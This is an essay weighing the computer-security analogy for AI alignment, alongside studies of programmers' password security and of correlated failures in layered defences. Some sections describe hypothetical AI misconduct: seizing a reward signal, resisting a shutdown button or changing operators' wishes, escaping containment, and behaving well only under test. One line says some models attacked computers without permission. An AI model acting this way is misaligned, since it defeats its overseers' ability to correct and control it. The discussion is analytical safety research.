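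This design removes the assumption about speed but adds others. The measure has to track the abilities that matter, the system has to take it often enough, and the suspension has to work. Yudkowsky accepts that such a design may still fail because of some other mistake, but he thinks that is better than a design that does harm while working as intended. The new assumptions are easier to check, because programmers can test a meter and a stop mechanism on a slow system but can't test how fast a future system will improve.

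He treats new abilities in the same way. An operator could list forbidden methods, watch the system, and press a button if it does something alarming, but that only works if the operator can react before the system causes a disaster. If the system may use only methods that an operator has approved, an operator who falls asleep causes a delay instead. This is a fail-safe default, and it has the usual drawback that someone who gets a thousand requests a day will probably start approving them unread.

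His third example is a rule against running a search that would hurt you if it found something. Engineers who let an AI look for ways out of its container, trusting that none exist, are relying on having thought of everything the AI might try.

### Searches that succeed too well

Yudkowsky had already made the comparison in *AI safety mindset*, one of many pages about alignment he wrote for Arbital, an online encyclopedia project. His main example is AIXI, a theoretical design for a general intelligence by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI chooses whatever actions will bring the highest total of a numerical reward signal. Hutter imagined that AIXI's makers would train it by controlling the signal. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing the signal from them. AIXI would then be working as designed, just as SmartWater is when somebody paints it on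 a neighbour's vase.

In another example, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested at a conference that an AI driven to improve its compression of sensory data would do science and make art. Science does help, because a law of motion takes less space than a table of positions, but the AI could improve its compression much more by building a device that encrypts an endless string of zeros and later reveals the key. The encrypted string looks random, so it can't be compressed until the key arrives, and then it shrinks to almost nothing. Yudkowsky suspects that Schmidhuber was reluctant to search hard for an answer he would not have liked.

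He also puts the comparison in logical terms, as a metaphor. A bridge engineer has to find one design that stands up, whereas a security engineer has to meet Saltzer and Schroeder's negative requirement that every attack must fail. Predicting what an optimizing AI will do involves a similar requirement, because the predicted action has to score higher than every alternative the system can find. AIXI considers every alternative by definition, which is why nobody could build it. How closely a real system resembles AIXI is one of the main points in dispute.

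### Directing, limiting and opposing

Yudkowsky proposes in Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* that designers should never put the operators and the AI in conflict. If the AI has an off switch, they should first ask how to make it want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard the switch. ("Want" here means roughly what the system's search favours, whether or not it feels anything.) Similarly, a nuclear power station has a concrete shell in case the core melts, but its operators don't run the reactor expecting a meltdown and relying on the shell to contain it.

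Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* applies the distinction in its title to internet access. Designers can direct an AI, so that it does good things online because it wants to and understands which things are good. They can limit it, so that it doesn't use a connection until they approve the internet as a subject for it to think about. Or they can oppose it, by cutting the cable and shielding the processors in case it can send radio signals. Yudkowsky would use opposition only as a fallback. In *Niceness is the first line of defense* (last edited in 2017), he advises designers to begin by imagining that none of the opposing measures exist.

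His distrust of opposition comes from stories like one on the *AI safety mindset* page, in which a builder keeps a password on a machine inside a fortress and proves mathematically that the program can only answer "Yep" or "Nope". But the program compares a guess with the password one letter at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with the right first letter gets a slightly slower "Nope". An attacker can therefore work out the password letter by letter, using at most 520 different guesses for 20 lower-case letters and repeating each often enough to average out network delays. The builder's proof covered the content of the answers but not their timing. Yudkowsky doubts that people could close all such gaps against an opponent much cleverer than any human, or know that they had.

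He therefore proposes the Omni Test: would this AI hurt us if it knew everything and could do anything? If so, the design is wrong, even if the AI is currently too weak to do any damage. The reasoning is the same as in the donotreply.com example, because the designers don't have to work out how weak an AI must be to be safe.

Passing the test is difficult. Suppose an AI with a shutdown button is told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee once it is off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. If the designers reward it for keeping the button working, it still prefers that nobody press the button. If they make it want people to be able to press the button whenever they wish, it has a reason to change what people wish. If they make it want to shut down when someone presses the button, it may build a second program to fetch the coffee. They could try to keep it from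 thinking about the button, but any accurate picture of the room includes the button. Yudkowsky called the question of how to follow his principle "a major open problem". Coral could recommend a hash because cryptographers had already invented one, but Yudkowsky could describe only the property he wanted, not a method for getting it.

### Stronger, weaker and unequal

In *Robustness to Scale* (2018), Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, generalized this way of checking a design by asking what happens to an alignment proposal when the AI's abilities change. A proposal is robust to scaling up if it does not depend on the system being too weak to cause trouble. A proposal fails this test if, for example, the designers restrict a system so that the best way to reach its goal has a side effect they like, and a stronger version finds a way round the restriction.

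A proposal can also depend on the system being strong enough. Garrabrant's example is an AI that predicts what people would approve of and stacks many of these predictions. If each of 100 predictions is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and one error spoils the result, the stack is right only about 37% of the time. He thought a weak system like this could end up pursuing a nearly random goal. His third kind of robustness concerns parts of a system that check each other. If one part suggests plans and another looks for flaws in them, greatly improving only the first could produce plans that exploit the checker's blind spots.

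Garrabrant's terms became popular among alignment researchers, though not everyone gave the three kinds equal weight. One commenter doubted that relative scale was as fundamental as the others, because developers often train both parts by the same method and there is no general reason to expect a large gap between them. *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, calls scaling down important, though its writer had not seen the point of it until recently. Developers can partly check for robustness to scaling down by measuring whether a component's capability is well above the level at which the design would fail. Robustness to scaling up is harder to check because the dangerous version does not exist yet.

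Garrabrant said that he became very worried about proposals that did not pass the test, partly because he expected large jumps in ability, but he did not claim that every safe design must pass it. He accepted that people might have to rely on less robust systems and be careful not to push them too far. The safety of that approach depends on the assumption that nobody who has the system will push it further.

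### Is there an opponent?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%, rejected the comparison with security in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argued that machine learning behaves unlike any other kind of engineering. Researchers can modify neural networks in ways that would not work for a cryptographic protocol. They can swap neighbouring layers with little loss of performance, and doubling a model's size usually improves it. They can also train copies of a model on two tasks, add up the changes, and get a model that is good at both.

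These facts show that networks tolerate rough handling, but not that they tolerate an attacker. In Anderson and Needham's terms, they are results from Murphy's computer. Pope himself notes that ChatGPT handled most ordinary conversations as OpenAI intended but failed quickly against a clever user. His list does count against a maxim in *Security Mindset*, a post by someone who has worked in computer security since 2000, that security doesn't happen by accident. Larger models often become more robust without anyone designing them to be, at least against some kinds of error.

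Pope's more important argument is that alignment usually has no adversary. If a filter stops 99% of new attacks, attackers will keep using the other 1%, and soon the filter will stop almost none. But if a training method produces good values 99% of the time, the training process will not search for ways around it. Pope wrote that ChatGPT's users try to break its rules, but ChatGPT itself does not.

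"99% of the time" could mean two things here. If it means that 99 of every 100 training runs produce a trustworthy system, a developer who trains 100 systems has about a 63% chance of getting at least one bad one. Testing might catch it, but if the system behaves well because it is being tested, the developer has an opponent. If it means that one system behaves well in 99% of situations, the risk depends on what causes the other 1%. Chance would produce those situations only occasionally, but a system whose own plans led it into them would reach them far more often. Pope agrees that the cause matters. He points out that people would also act badly under torture but try hard not to be tortured, and he thinks an AI that avoids inputs that would corrupt it is much easier to make than one that no input could corrupt. He gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a hospital scenario involving such inputs, and its answers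 almost always included alerting the staff. That is encouraging but weak evidence, since what a model says it would do may differ from what it does.

He also accepts that a badly misaligned AI would be an opponent, and says researchers should therefore avoid creating one. Yudkowsky recommends the same thing in his non-adversarial principle. So they disagree mainly about how likely ordinary training is to produce such a system.

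An early commenter on Arbital identified a gap in Yudkowsky's case. In one kind of failure, you get what you optimized for and regret it, as with AIXI's reward. In another, you optimize for one thing and get a system that pursues something else. The commenter thought it defensible to assume that "maximisers might maximise really well", but "considerably more speculative" to assume that gradient descent, the standard method of training a network by many small corrections to its internal numbers, may produce a malicious superintelligence whenever it does something impressive. In his view, the page did not defend the second assumption.

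The reply was that evolution selected human ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people have no explicit drive to do so. A system that pursues the wrong goal might also pretend to pursue the right one, so its makers would need a cryptographer's caution about whether they had found every difference. Pope disputes the example, arguing that evolution shaped the genome, which sets up how a person learns, and that each person then acquires values from experience. He compares people before and after the invention of ice cream to two systems trained on different data, because people learn to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding. Gradient descent works directly on what the system learns, so he says developers should avoid rewarding bad actions, though he admits this is hard when they don't know exactly what their reward function rewards. His objection considerably weakens evolution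 as a forecast of how an AI will behave outside training, but not the narrower point that a search for one thing can produce a mind that aims at another.

Another reply to Pope is that the training process can cause trouble without thinking, because it searches for whatever scores well. If developers notice a flaw in the score and forbid exploiting it, the search moves to the next-best option, which may exploit a slightly different version of the same flaw. So whether the comparison with security holds depends on what is doing the searching.

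| Situation | What is searching | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Users try to make a chatbot break its rules | The users | Yes, this is ordinary computer security |
| Developers train on a score that only partly matches their aims | The training process | Partly: it finds flaws in the score but does not plan against the developers |
| The trained system plans towards a goal nobody intended | The system | Yes, if it can recognise safeguards and is able to get round them |
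| The trained system wants what its makers want | Nothing inside it | Only for attacks from outside |

Pope was describing the chatbots of early 2023. Developers have since given models tools and let them work alone for hours, and some models have attacked computers without permission, so "no opponent" may no longer describe every system.

### Practice before the attempt that counts

The security argument may also go wrong by assuming that nobody can learn from mistakes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, made this objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people have to get alignment right the first time they run a system that could overpower them, but argued that they can learn before then from weaker systems, which allow experiments and failures that do little harm. He also thought that no single success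 has to be decisive, because aligned systems of moderate ability could help with alignment research, demonstrate the danger of unaligned ones, and take up opportunities that an unaligned system would otherwise use to grow.

Yudkowsky would reply that weak systems can be misleading. The *AI safety mindset* page links to a warning about AI that works often enough for people to stop being careful, like a robotic car that steers almost perfectly but sometimes heads off a cliff. It also gives the example of a space probe whose software would crash if seven planets lined up. NASA would fix the software even though nobody expects that to happen, much as OpenBSD's developers treat every crash as a security hole.

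Which side is right depends on whether failures in weaker systems resemble those in stronger ones. A flawed reward will probably cause visible problems early and often, but a system that breaks a rule only when it can hide the violation may pass every earlier test. Christiano's position is stronger if abilities grow gradually, leaving many intermediate systems to study. Garrabrant's worry about sudden jumps counts against it.

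The commenter on Arbital raised a related objection about priorities. Some flaws make a safety method useless in practice, for instance by making AI a hundred times as expensive to run, while others trouble mainly people who apply the security mindset. He chose to work on the first kind, and wanted anyone who prioritized the second to show that those flaws were more likely to prove fatal or easier to fix. He guessed that early cryptographers would have done well to find workable ideas first and harden them later. This conflicts with Coral's claim that nobody can add security to a finished product, but a research idea is much easier to abandon than a product with customers.

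Pope goes further and thinks suspicion can lead research astray. His example is statistical learning theory, which predicted that very large networks would memorise their training data and fail on anything new, so its experts had good reasons to dismiss the approach that worked. He also asks the reader to imagine a parenting manual based on the security mindset. A commenter on Pope's post replied that children already have some strategy for learning values from those around them, and an AI may not. The commenter added that some teaching does resemble security work, such as choosing examples so carefully that pupils can't infer the wrong rule.

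Differences in feedback are a harder problem for the comparison between security and alignment. If somebody steals a password file, everyone agrees that the defence failed, but Pope notes that alignment researchers rarely get such a clear result. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to value human happiness, recognised from faces and voices. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence trained this way would fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's plan would work, but he also doubts the objection, because it assumes that a trained agent tries to maximise its reward. He thinks reward shapes an agent's habits of thought without becoming its goal.

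Yudkowsky saw the same difficulty. He wanted people who claimed expertise in AI safety to have found flaws that others could verify, and he valued AIXI partly because it was defined mathematically, so Hutter could not say he had meant something else. MIRI's researchers used to ask newcomers to write a short program that would destroy the world if it ran on an infinitely fast computer, and then argued about what it would do. This exercise gives clear answers about those programs, but Pope disputes that the answers carry over to a neural network, which nobody wrote line by line.

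### The argument since 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated their case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they argue that AI companies are trying to build something smarter than humans at everything, and that succeeding would end life on Earth. The book compares alignment with launching a space probe, running a nuclear reactor and securing a computer. In computer security, attackers look for edge cases that testing missed, and the book argues that a superintelligence would likewise push its makers' safeguards into conditions they never tried. The probe comparison also offers a reply to Christiano, since engineers learn a great deal on the ground but still can't repair the probe after launch.

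The book's security argument is close to the 2017 dialogue's, but its practical conclusion is bleaker. The dialogue described how one might set up an AGI, whereas the book argues that nobody should build a superintelligence. That conclusion follows from treating the non-adversarial principle as both necessary and unsolved. Yudkowsky had lost hope in a technical solution well before the book. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that in April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, supposedly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity".

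Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the outcome. Their title recalls Herley's objection to security advice. If someone claims that a sufficiently intelligent system would defeat a given safeguard, the safeguard's success against today's systems cannot refute the claim. But developers can test part of the claim by checking whether a safeguard holds less well against each more capable model. If it held equally well across many generations, that would count against Yudkowsky and Soares, though it would not settle what a superintelligence could do.

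These exchanges have not brought the two sides closer. The clearest change of mind within the dispute was at Conjecture, on the narrow question of scaling down. The biggest came long before the dialogues, from Yudkowsky, who did the most to bring the security mindset into alignment. He originally wanted to build AGI, and turned to the dangers after concluding that a very capable system would not share human values by default.

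## Studies of programmers and students

Coral's claims about ordinary programmers are easier to test by experiment than arguments about future AI systems. She says that deep security is rare and that she knows no reliable way to teach it, and her evidence is the number of prosperous websites with bad password rules. Between 2017 and 2020, Alena Naiakshina, Anastasia Danilova and others at the University of Bonn tested programmers on almost the same example. They asked people to write the part of a website that stores passwords and checked how many of them hashed the passwords.

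### Passwords in plain text

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) gave 20 computer science students a working day each to write the registration code for a social network. They asked ten of the students to store the passwords securely. They told the other ten that the study was about how easy some Java programming tools were to use, and did not mention security. Half of each group used Spring, a web framework with an optional password-hashing function. The rest used JavaServer Faces (JSF), which has no such function, so programmers have to write their own or find a library.

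None of the ten students who had been told nothing about security stored the passwords securely. Ignorance explains only part of this. In interviews afterwards, all five of them who had used Spring could explain hashing, and four could also explain salting. One student in the other group could explain neither, but he called Spring's function and got one of the four best scores in the study. Almost all the participants said they would have done better work for a company, and some expected a supervisor to raise security. One of them said, "There is definitely another person that understood these kinds of things."

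Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, enlarged the experiment to 40 students, including 18 of the original 20. Again, none of the students who weren't asked to store the passwords securely did so. Two of these 20 tried, and one had it working until he accidentally deleted part of his code. Of the 20 who were asked, 14 tried and 12 succeeded. The six who didn't try said that technical problems had stopped them from getting that far.

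The students might have been careless because no real user could be harmed. For *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues therefore posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired 43 freelance Java programmers to finish a photo-sharing site for €100 or €200. If a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, they asked for secure storage. Only one of the 43 said he had suspected a study.

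The researchers scored every solution from 0 to 7, with points for features such as a random salt and enough repetitions of the hash to slow an attacker down. The seventh point was for a memory-hard function, which needs so much memory that attackers can't cheaply run many copies at once. Nobody earned it, so a score of 6 means the programmer followed the usual standards of the time. The table shows the scores for the 40 students and for the freelancers' first submissions.

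| Participants | Asked for security? | Some kind of hash | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 students | No | 0 | 0 |
| 20 students | Yes | 12 | 9 |
| 22 freelancers | No | 4 | 2 |
| 21 freelancers | Yes | 13 | 5 |

Asking for security made a large difference in both groups, but many people who were trying to be secure still chose weak methods. Five of the 13 prompted freelancers who used a hash chose MD5, an old and very fast function, without a salt. Eight freelancers at some point used Base64, which only rewrites text in another alphabet and which anyone can reverse without a key. One explained that the clear password was no longer visible. Of the 18 who delivered plain text and then received the client's request, 12 switched to a hash, but only four of them reached a score of 6. Another of the 12 called the request "a piece of cake" and added unsalted MD5 in ten minutes.

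Some freelancers thought of security as an extra that the client had to order, and one asked for another €20 to add it. Freelancers also accepted the €100 offer less often when the job description mentioned security (11 of 31) than when it did not (12 of 18). This fits Maxwell's explanation of bad websites, that most programmers and companies have little reason to care, better than it fits a shortage of talent. But incentives alone don't explain why eight of the 21 freelancers who had explicit instructions still handed in a first version with no hash.

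The researchers assigned people to the two conditions at random, so their experiments are good evidence that asking for security changes what programmers do. They are much weaker evidence about how common good habits are. If one student in ten would hash passwords unasked, a sample of 20 would include none of them about 12% of the time. The students also all came from one university, and the freelancers from one website.

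The group checked some of these limits. Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, repeated the freelance job but announced it as a study, and found that presenting it as a real job had not had a large effect. Naiakshina (2020), in *Don't Blame Developers!*, added 36 programmers employed by companies. They submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students and chose better settings than either students or freelancers, but they too did better when asked for security. Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022), in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, concluded that students are acceptable stand-ins for professionals when comparing conditions, but not when measuring how well professionals do. They also described an experiment in which 44 freelancers reviewed someone else's insecure password code instead of writing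 their own. Here too, asking for security made reviewers more aware of it.

### A solution that anyone can copy

In a study by Naiakshina and colleagues, all 12 students who stored passwords securely had copied code from the web, while 23 others copied nothing and failed to store them securely. The result surprised the team because earlier researchers had mostly blamed copied code for making software less secure.

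This makes it hard to use the experiments to test Coral's claim that deep security is rare. In her dialogue, hashing the passwords shows the deeper skill because it removes the assumption that nobody will read the file. But cryptographers worked that out decades ago, so a student who pastes in a few lines of bcrypt, a standard slow hash function, gets a deep defence without needing the deeper skill. The experiments measured whether people thought of the danger, which is ordinary paranoia, and whether they knew or could find the standard answer. They didn't measure whether anyone could have invented that answer, or would notice a similar assumption in a system that has no tutorial.

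These studies weaken Coral's inference that bad websites show a lack of talent, since several students understood hashing and left it out. They are also fairly good news for projects without a central authority, because people of ordinary ability can use a good defence that someone else has worked out, if it is the easiest one to find. Unfortunately, bad defences spread in the same way. Six freelancers had copied MD5, and one student followed a 2013 tutorial and used 1,000 repetitions of the hash when NIST was recommending 10,000.

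A framework could avoid relying on tutorials by using a fail-safe default, hashing every password unless the programmer turned this off. In 2017, Naiakshina and colleagues looked for such a framework among the popular ones and found none. They thought it would be hard to build because a framework can't easily tell a password from other text. Leaving programmers to look for a hashing function themselves does not work very well. In an older competition that they describe, nine teams of professionals had 30 hours to build the same web application. Many of the frameworks supported secure password storage, but the teams almost never used it.

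One password study came closer to the exercise Coral recommends, which is to write down why you believe a system is secure. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues asked 138 developers to write code to store a password, and had half of them first write a specification of how the code should behave. The developers often failed to store the password securely, but writing the specification had a small positive effect. That is mildly encouraging for Coral's method, although someone writing a specification can just state what they hope is true, as Amber does when she says the login system keeps attackers out, without listing the facts on which that depends.

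### Building and breaking

A test of design ability needs a problem that people can't solve by copying one function. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest that comes closer to this. Teams first build a program to a given specification and earn points for correctness and speed. They then attack each other's programs, and finally the builders fix the problems the attackers found. One task was to write a program that logs who enters and leaves an art gallery. The program had to prevent an attacker who had the log file, but not the secret token protecting it, from reading the log or altering it undetected.

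The organisers ran three contests in 2015 with 116 teams. Teams that wrote in C or C++ produced the fastest programs, but teams that used other languages with strict type checking were less likely to have a security flaw. Shorter programs tended to score better, which is consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of economy of mechanism. These are only correlations, because the teams chose their own languages, and better programmers may prefer certain languages and write less code.

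For *Understanding security mistakes developers make* (2020), Votipka, Fulton and colleagues spent six months studying 94 programs from these contests and the 866 attacks that other teams had submitted against them. They separated simple slips, such as a mistake in the program's logic, from errors that came from misunderstanding a security concept. For instance, a team might encrypt the gallery log and not realise that an attacker who can't read it may still be able to change it. Only 21% of the programs contained a simple slip, while 78% contained a vulnerability that came from a misunderstanding.

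This is probably the best evidence for Coral's view that many security failures begin in the designer's reasoning. More careful typing or more testing would not have helped the team with the gallery log, because the program did what the team intended. The participants also had some security training and knew that others would attack their work, so the explanation that nobody had asked for security does not apply. But most of the concepts they misunderstood are in textbooks. A team that had learned them would have avoided the vulnerabilities without the rarer ability to question assumptions that no textbook mentions.

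The organisers also told every team in advance what the attacker could do. Coral worries mainly that such a description will be wrong, as it was for Needham and Schroeder's protocol when a dishonest user joined the network. Changing the threat model after the teams submitted their programs would test something closer to her skill, because a design that rests on fewer assumptions should lose less when one of them fails.

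The contests also bear on whether good attackers are also good defenders. Ruef and colleagues found that teams that had built successfully were significantly better at finding security flaws in other teams' programs. In *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?*, Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos (2015) studied a security class of 75 students at New York University, in which each student wrote a defensive program and programs to attack the others. Students who wrote good defences tended to write effective attacks, but effective attackers did not reliably write good defences.

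One would expect that pattern if defence requires everything that attack does and something more, which is roughly what Yudkowsky claims. But it could also arise because an attacker needs to find only one flaw, so a mediocre programmer may get lucky, while a defender has to avoid them all. The study covered one assignment in one class, and Hooshangi and her co-authors said that more work was needed to find out what caused what. They suggested that teachers might do better to emphasise defence.

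### Teaching people to attack

Many well-known exercises emphasise attack instead. The examination on the digits of pi that Coral mentions is real. Conti and Caroland (2011) described it in *Embracing the Kobayashi Maru*, named after a training exercise in *Star Trek* that nobody can win honestly. They set the examination at short notice and expected the students to cheat, but anyone they caught would fail. The students had to study the room, the examiners and the rules to find a gap that the examiners had overlooked.

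The cheating exercise is excellent practice in noticing what other people take for granted. But the students played the attacker throughout, while the examiners had the harder job of defending the examination. An exercise for the deeper half of security mindset might ask students to design an examination on which cheating would not help. One answer is to let everyone bring notes and set questions that notes can't answer, so that examiners don't have to look for hidden notes.

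Tadayoshi Kohno's security reviews at the University of Washington, which Schneier admired, include some defence. A student picks a product and writes down what is worth protecting, who might attack it, where it seems weak, and what its makers could do about each weakness. Repeating this for pill boxes and traffic lights may well build the habit of asking such questions unprompted, a habit the Bonn students lacked. The format tends to produce a list of weaknesses with a remedy for each, which is ordinary paranoia in Yudkowsky's sense. A student could also propose a redesign that removes several weaknesses at once, but the format doesn't require it.

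The 40 students in the Bonn experiments had taken between zero and four security courses, and Naiakshina and colleagues found no significant relationship between the number taken and whether a student stored passwords securely. Only 12 solutions were secure, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect. Unlike an examination, their experiment measured what people do when they are thinking about something else.

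In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018) taught a structured form of threat modelling to 25 staff at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computers. Using the method, which came from military planning, participants identified what the organisation most needed to do its job, what that depended on, and how an opponent might attack it. After 30 days, 20 of the 25 were using the method in their daily work without reminders. After 120 days, measures that participants designed and the city adopted had blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts, and led to the repair of three vulnerabilities in public servers.

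These results are unusually concrete, and they are evidence against the idea that security thinking is untrainable. But there was no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway, and the staff were already security professionals. The counts also favour defences against known kinds of attack, because an intrusion attempt that hits a new barrier leaves a record, while a redesign that makes an attack pointless may leave nothing to count. Herley described this difficulty, which affects almost any attempt to measure deep security in a working organisation.

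For *The security mindset* (2023), Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified with a short description of the mindset, and asked them to describe it themselves. From the interviews they drew out three connected activities: monitoring the world for anomalies, investigating an anomaly until it reveals a flaw, and evaluating whether the flaw matters in context. Participants thought the three activities developed in different ways. Some also described downsides, including strain on their mental health, friction with colleagues and trouble in their private lives.

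Schneier was monitoring and investigating when he read the card in the ant farm. Evaluating is a useful corrective to that example, since most flaws aren't worth fixing. Redesigning a system so that the flaw no longer matters is not one of the three activities, perhaps because security professionals think of it as engineering. Interviews like these can show how people understand their own ability, but not how rare it is, because the researchers chose only people who claimed to have it. They also can't show that those people perform better than anyone else. The Bonn results are a reason to be cautious about such claims, since 14 of the 30 freelancers who said that they store passwords securely even without instructions had just sent in an insecure first version.

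### Code written with an AI assistant

Programmers now leave much of the copying to AI assistants, which changes the question of who asks for security. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional Java developers two tasks each, one with GitHub Copilot and one without AI. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. The usual mistake is to accept any certificate, the document by which a server proves its identity, which lets an impostor intercept the connection and read everything sent over it. The other task was to let a desktop program count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission.

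Copilot helped the developers write working code but did not significantly improve its security. All the participants knew that the researchers would judge security as well as correctness, but only two mentioned security in their prompts, and many did not realise that their finished code was insecure. When the researchers later wrote prompts that specifically addressed security, Copilot avoided some of the mistakes but not all. Copilot was running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was about two years old when the paper appeared, so newer assistants may do better.

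Mousavi and colleagues summarise studies of even older assistants, whose results conflict. In one study of 47 students and professionals, participants wrote less secure code with an assistant and were more likely to overestimate the code's security. In another, of 58 students, those with an assistant made at most 10% more critical security errors than those without. A third, with 25 participants, found an improvement only on the harder of two problems.

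Assistants sometimes raise security unasked. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) identified 102 real conversations between developers and ChatGPT that mentioned security. ChatGPT raised the subject itself in 69 of them. Most of these mentions were general, such as a reminder to keep users' privacy in mind, but 24 included details that fitted the developer's own program, and 14 led the developer to ask more. In one case ChatGPT mentioned a safer way to send commands to a database, and the developer asked it to rewrite the code that way. The sample includes only conversations that mentioned security, so we can't tell from it how often ChatGPT failed to raise security when it should have.

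When the request does mention security, assistants seem to know the standard answer to Coral's password example. *Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030* (2024) reports asking ChatGPT five times to store a password securely. Four of the answers used bcrypt with a generated salt, which is better than most of the freelancers did in 2019. Five answers are very few, though, and asking for secure storage put ChatGPT in the position of the students who knew what the study was about.

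In the largest of the recent experiments, reported in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) also told all the participants to be careful. They had 159 freelancers build a small Python website where users could register, log in and keep a list of links. A third of the freelancers used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers gave each program up to five points for such things as storing passwords properly and resisting commands hidden in a form. They found no significant difference between the three groups. They had chosen a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small benefit or harm.

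Programming experience significantly improved security, and Gemini did not make up for a lack of it. This differs from the Bonn studies of students and freelancers, in which years of Java experience made no measurable difference. The new sample was larger and ranged from one to 40 years of experience, so it was more likely to reveal an effect. The result is also in tension with Coral's view that security skill is separate from programming ability, at least for ordinary paranoia. The five flaws that the researchers looked for are among the best documented in the field, and a programmer can learn to avoid them from experience without ever having to redesign a system so that it no longer relies on an assumption that might fail.

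## Experiments on layered and redesigned defences

Coral prefers one hash to seven hidden keys because she expects stacked defences to fail together and a good redesign to hold. Since the 1980s, engineers have been testing whether supposedly independent safeguards fail together, and in the last two years researchers have tried both stacked and redesigned defences on AI models.

### What seven layers are worth

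Suppose a system has seven protective layers, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all seven fail together once in 10⁷ attempts. Now suppose that 5% of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats every layer at once, such as the stolen key ring in the jeweller's shop. That cause defeats the system with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or once in 200 attempts, which is about 50,000 times as often as the first calculation suggested.

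| Layers | Joint failure rate if independent | Joint failure rate with 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0059 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0051 |
| 7 | 0.0000001 | 0.0050 |

The 5% is illustrative, and the true share varies from system to system. But adding layers can't reduce the failure rate below the rate at which a common cause defeats them all. In this example an eighth layer would make no noticeable difference, while halving the common-cause share would roughly halve the failure rate. A single defence that failed one time in 1,000 would be better than all seven layers together.

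*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) quotes the American nuclear regulator's definition of defence in depth, which requires the layers to be independent. It also describes an accident in January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, so a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. Multiplying the four mechanisms' failure probabilities would have badly underestimated the risk, because the failures were not independent.

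An attacker makes this worse, because in the model inputs arrive at random, while he looks for inputs that beat every layer at once. If one input in 200 beats all seven layers, he needs about 200 random attempts, and far fewer if he understands what the layers have in common. Even independent layers may not help much. Suppose he can tell which layer stopped him, and can change the part of his input that beats one layer without spoiling the rest. He can then work through the layers one at a time, as with a padlock that gives slightly at each correct digit, and needs about ten attempts per layer, or 70 in all, instead of ten million.

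### Twenty-seven programs for one missile

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method works best if separately written programs fail independently. To test whether they do, Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other.

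Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

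Several students made the same plausible errors in reasoning. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. All the common mistakes Knight and Leveson had examined appeared at both universities. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

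Knight and Leveson had tested only one small problem, so they concluded that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and the pair responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A more basic difficulty is that testing can't confirm independence when failures are very rare. To show with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in ten million inputs, testers would need about 30 million trials without a joint failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at the reliability life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify accepting it without experiments.

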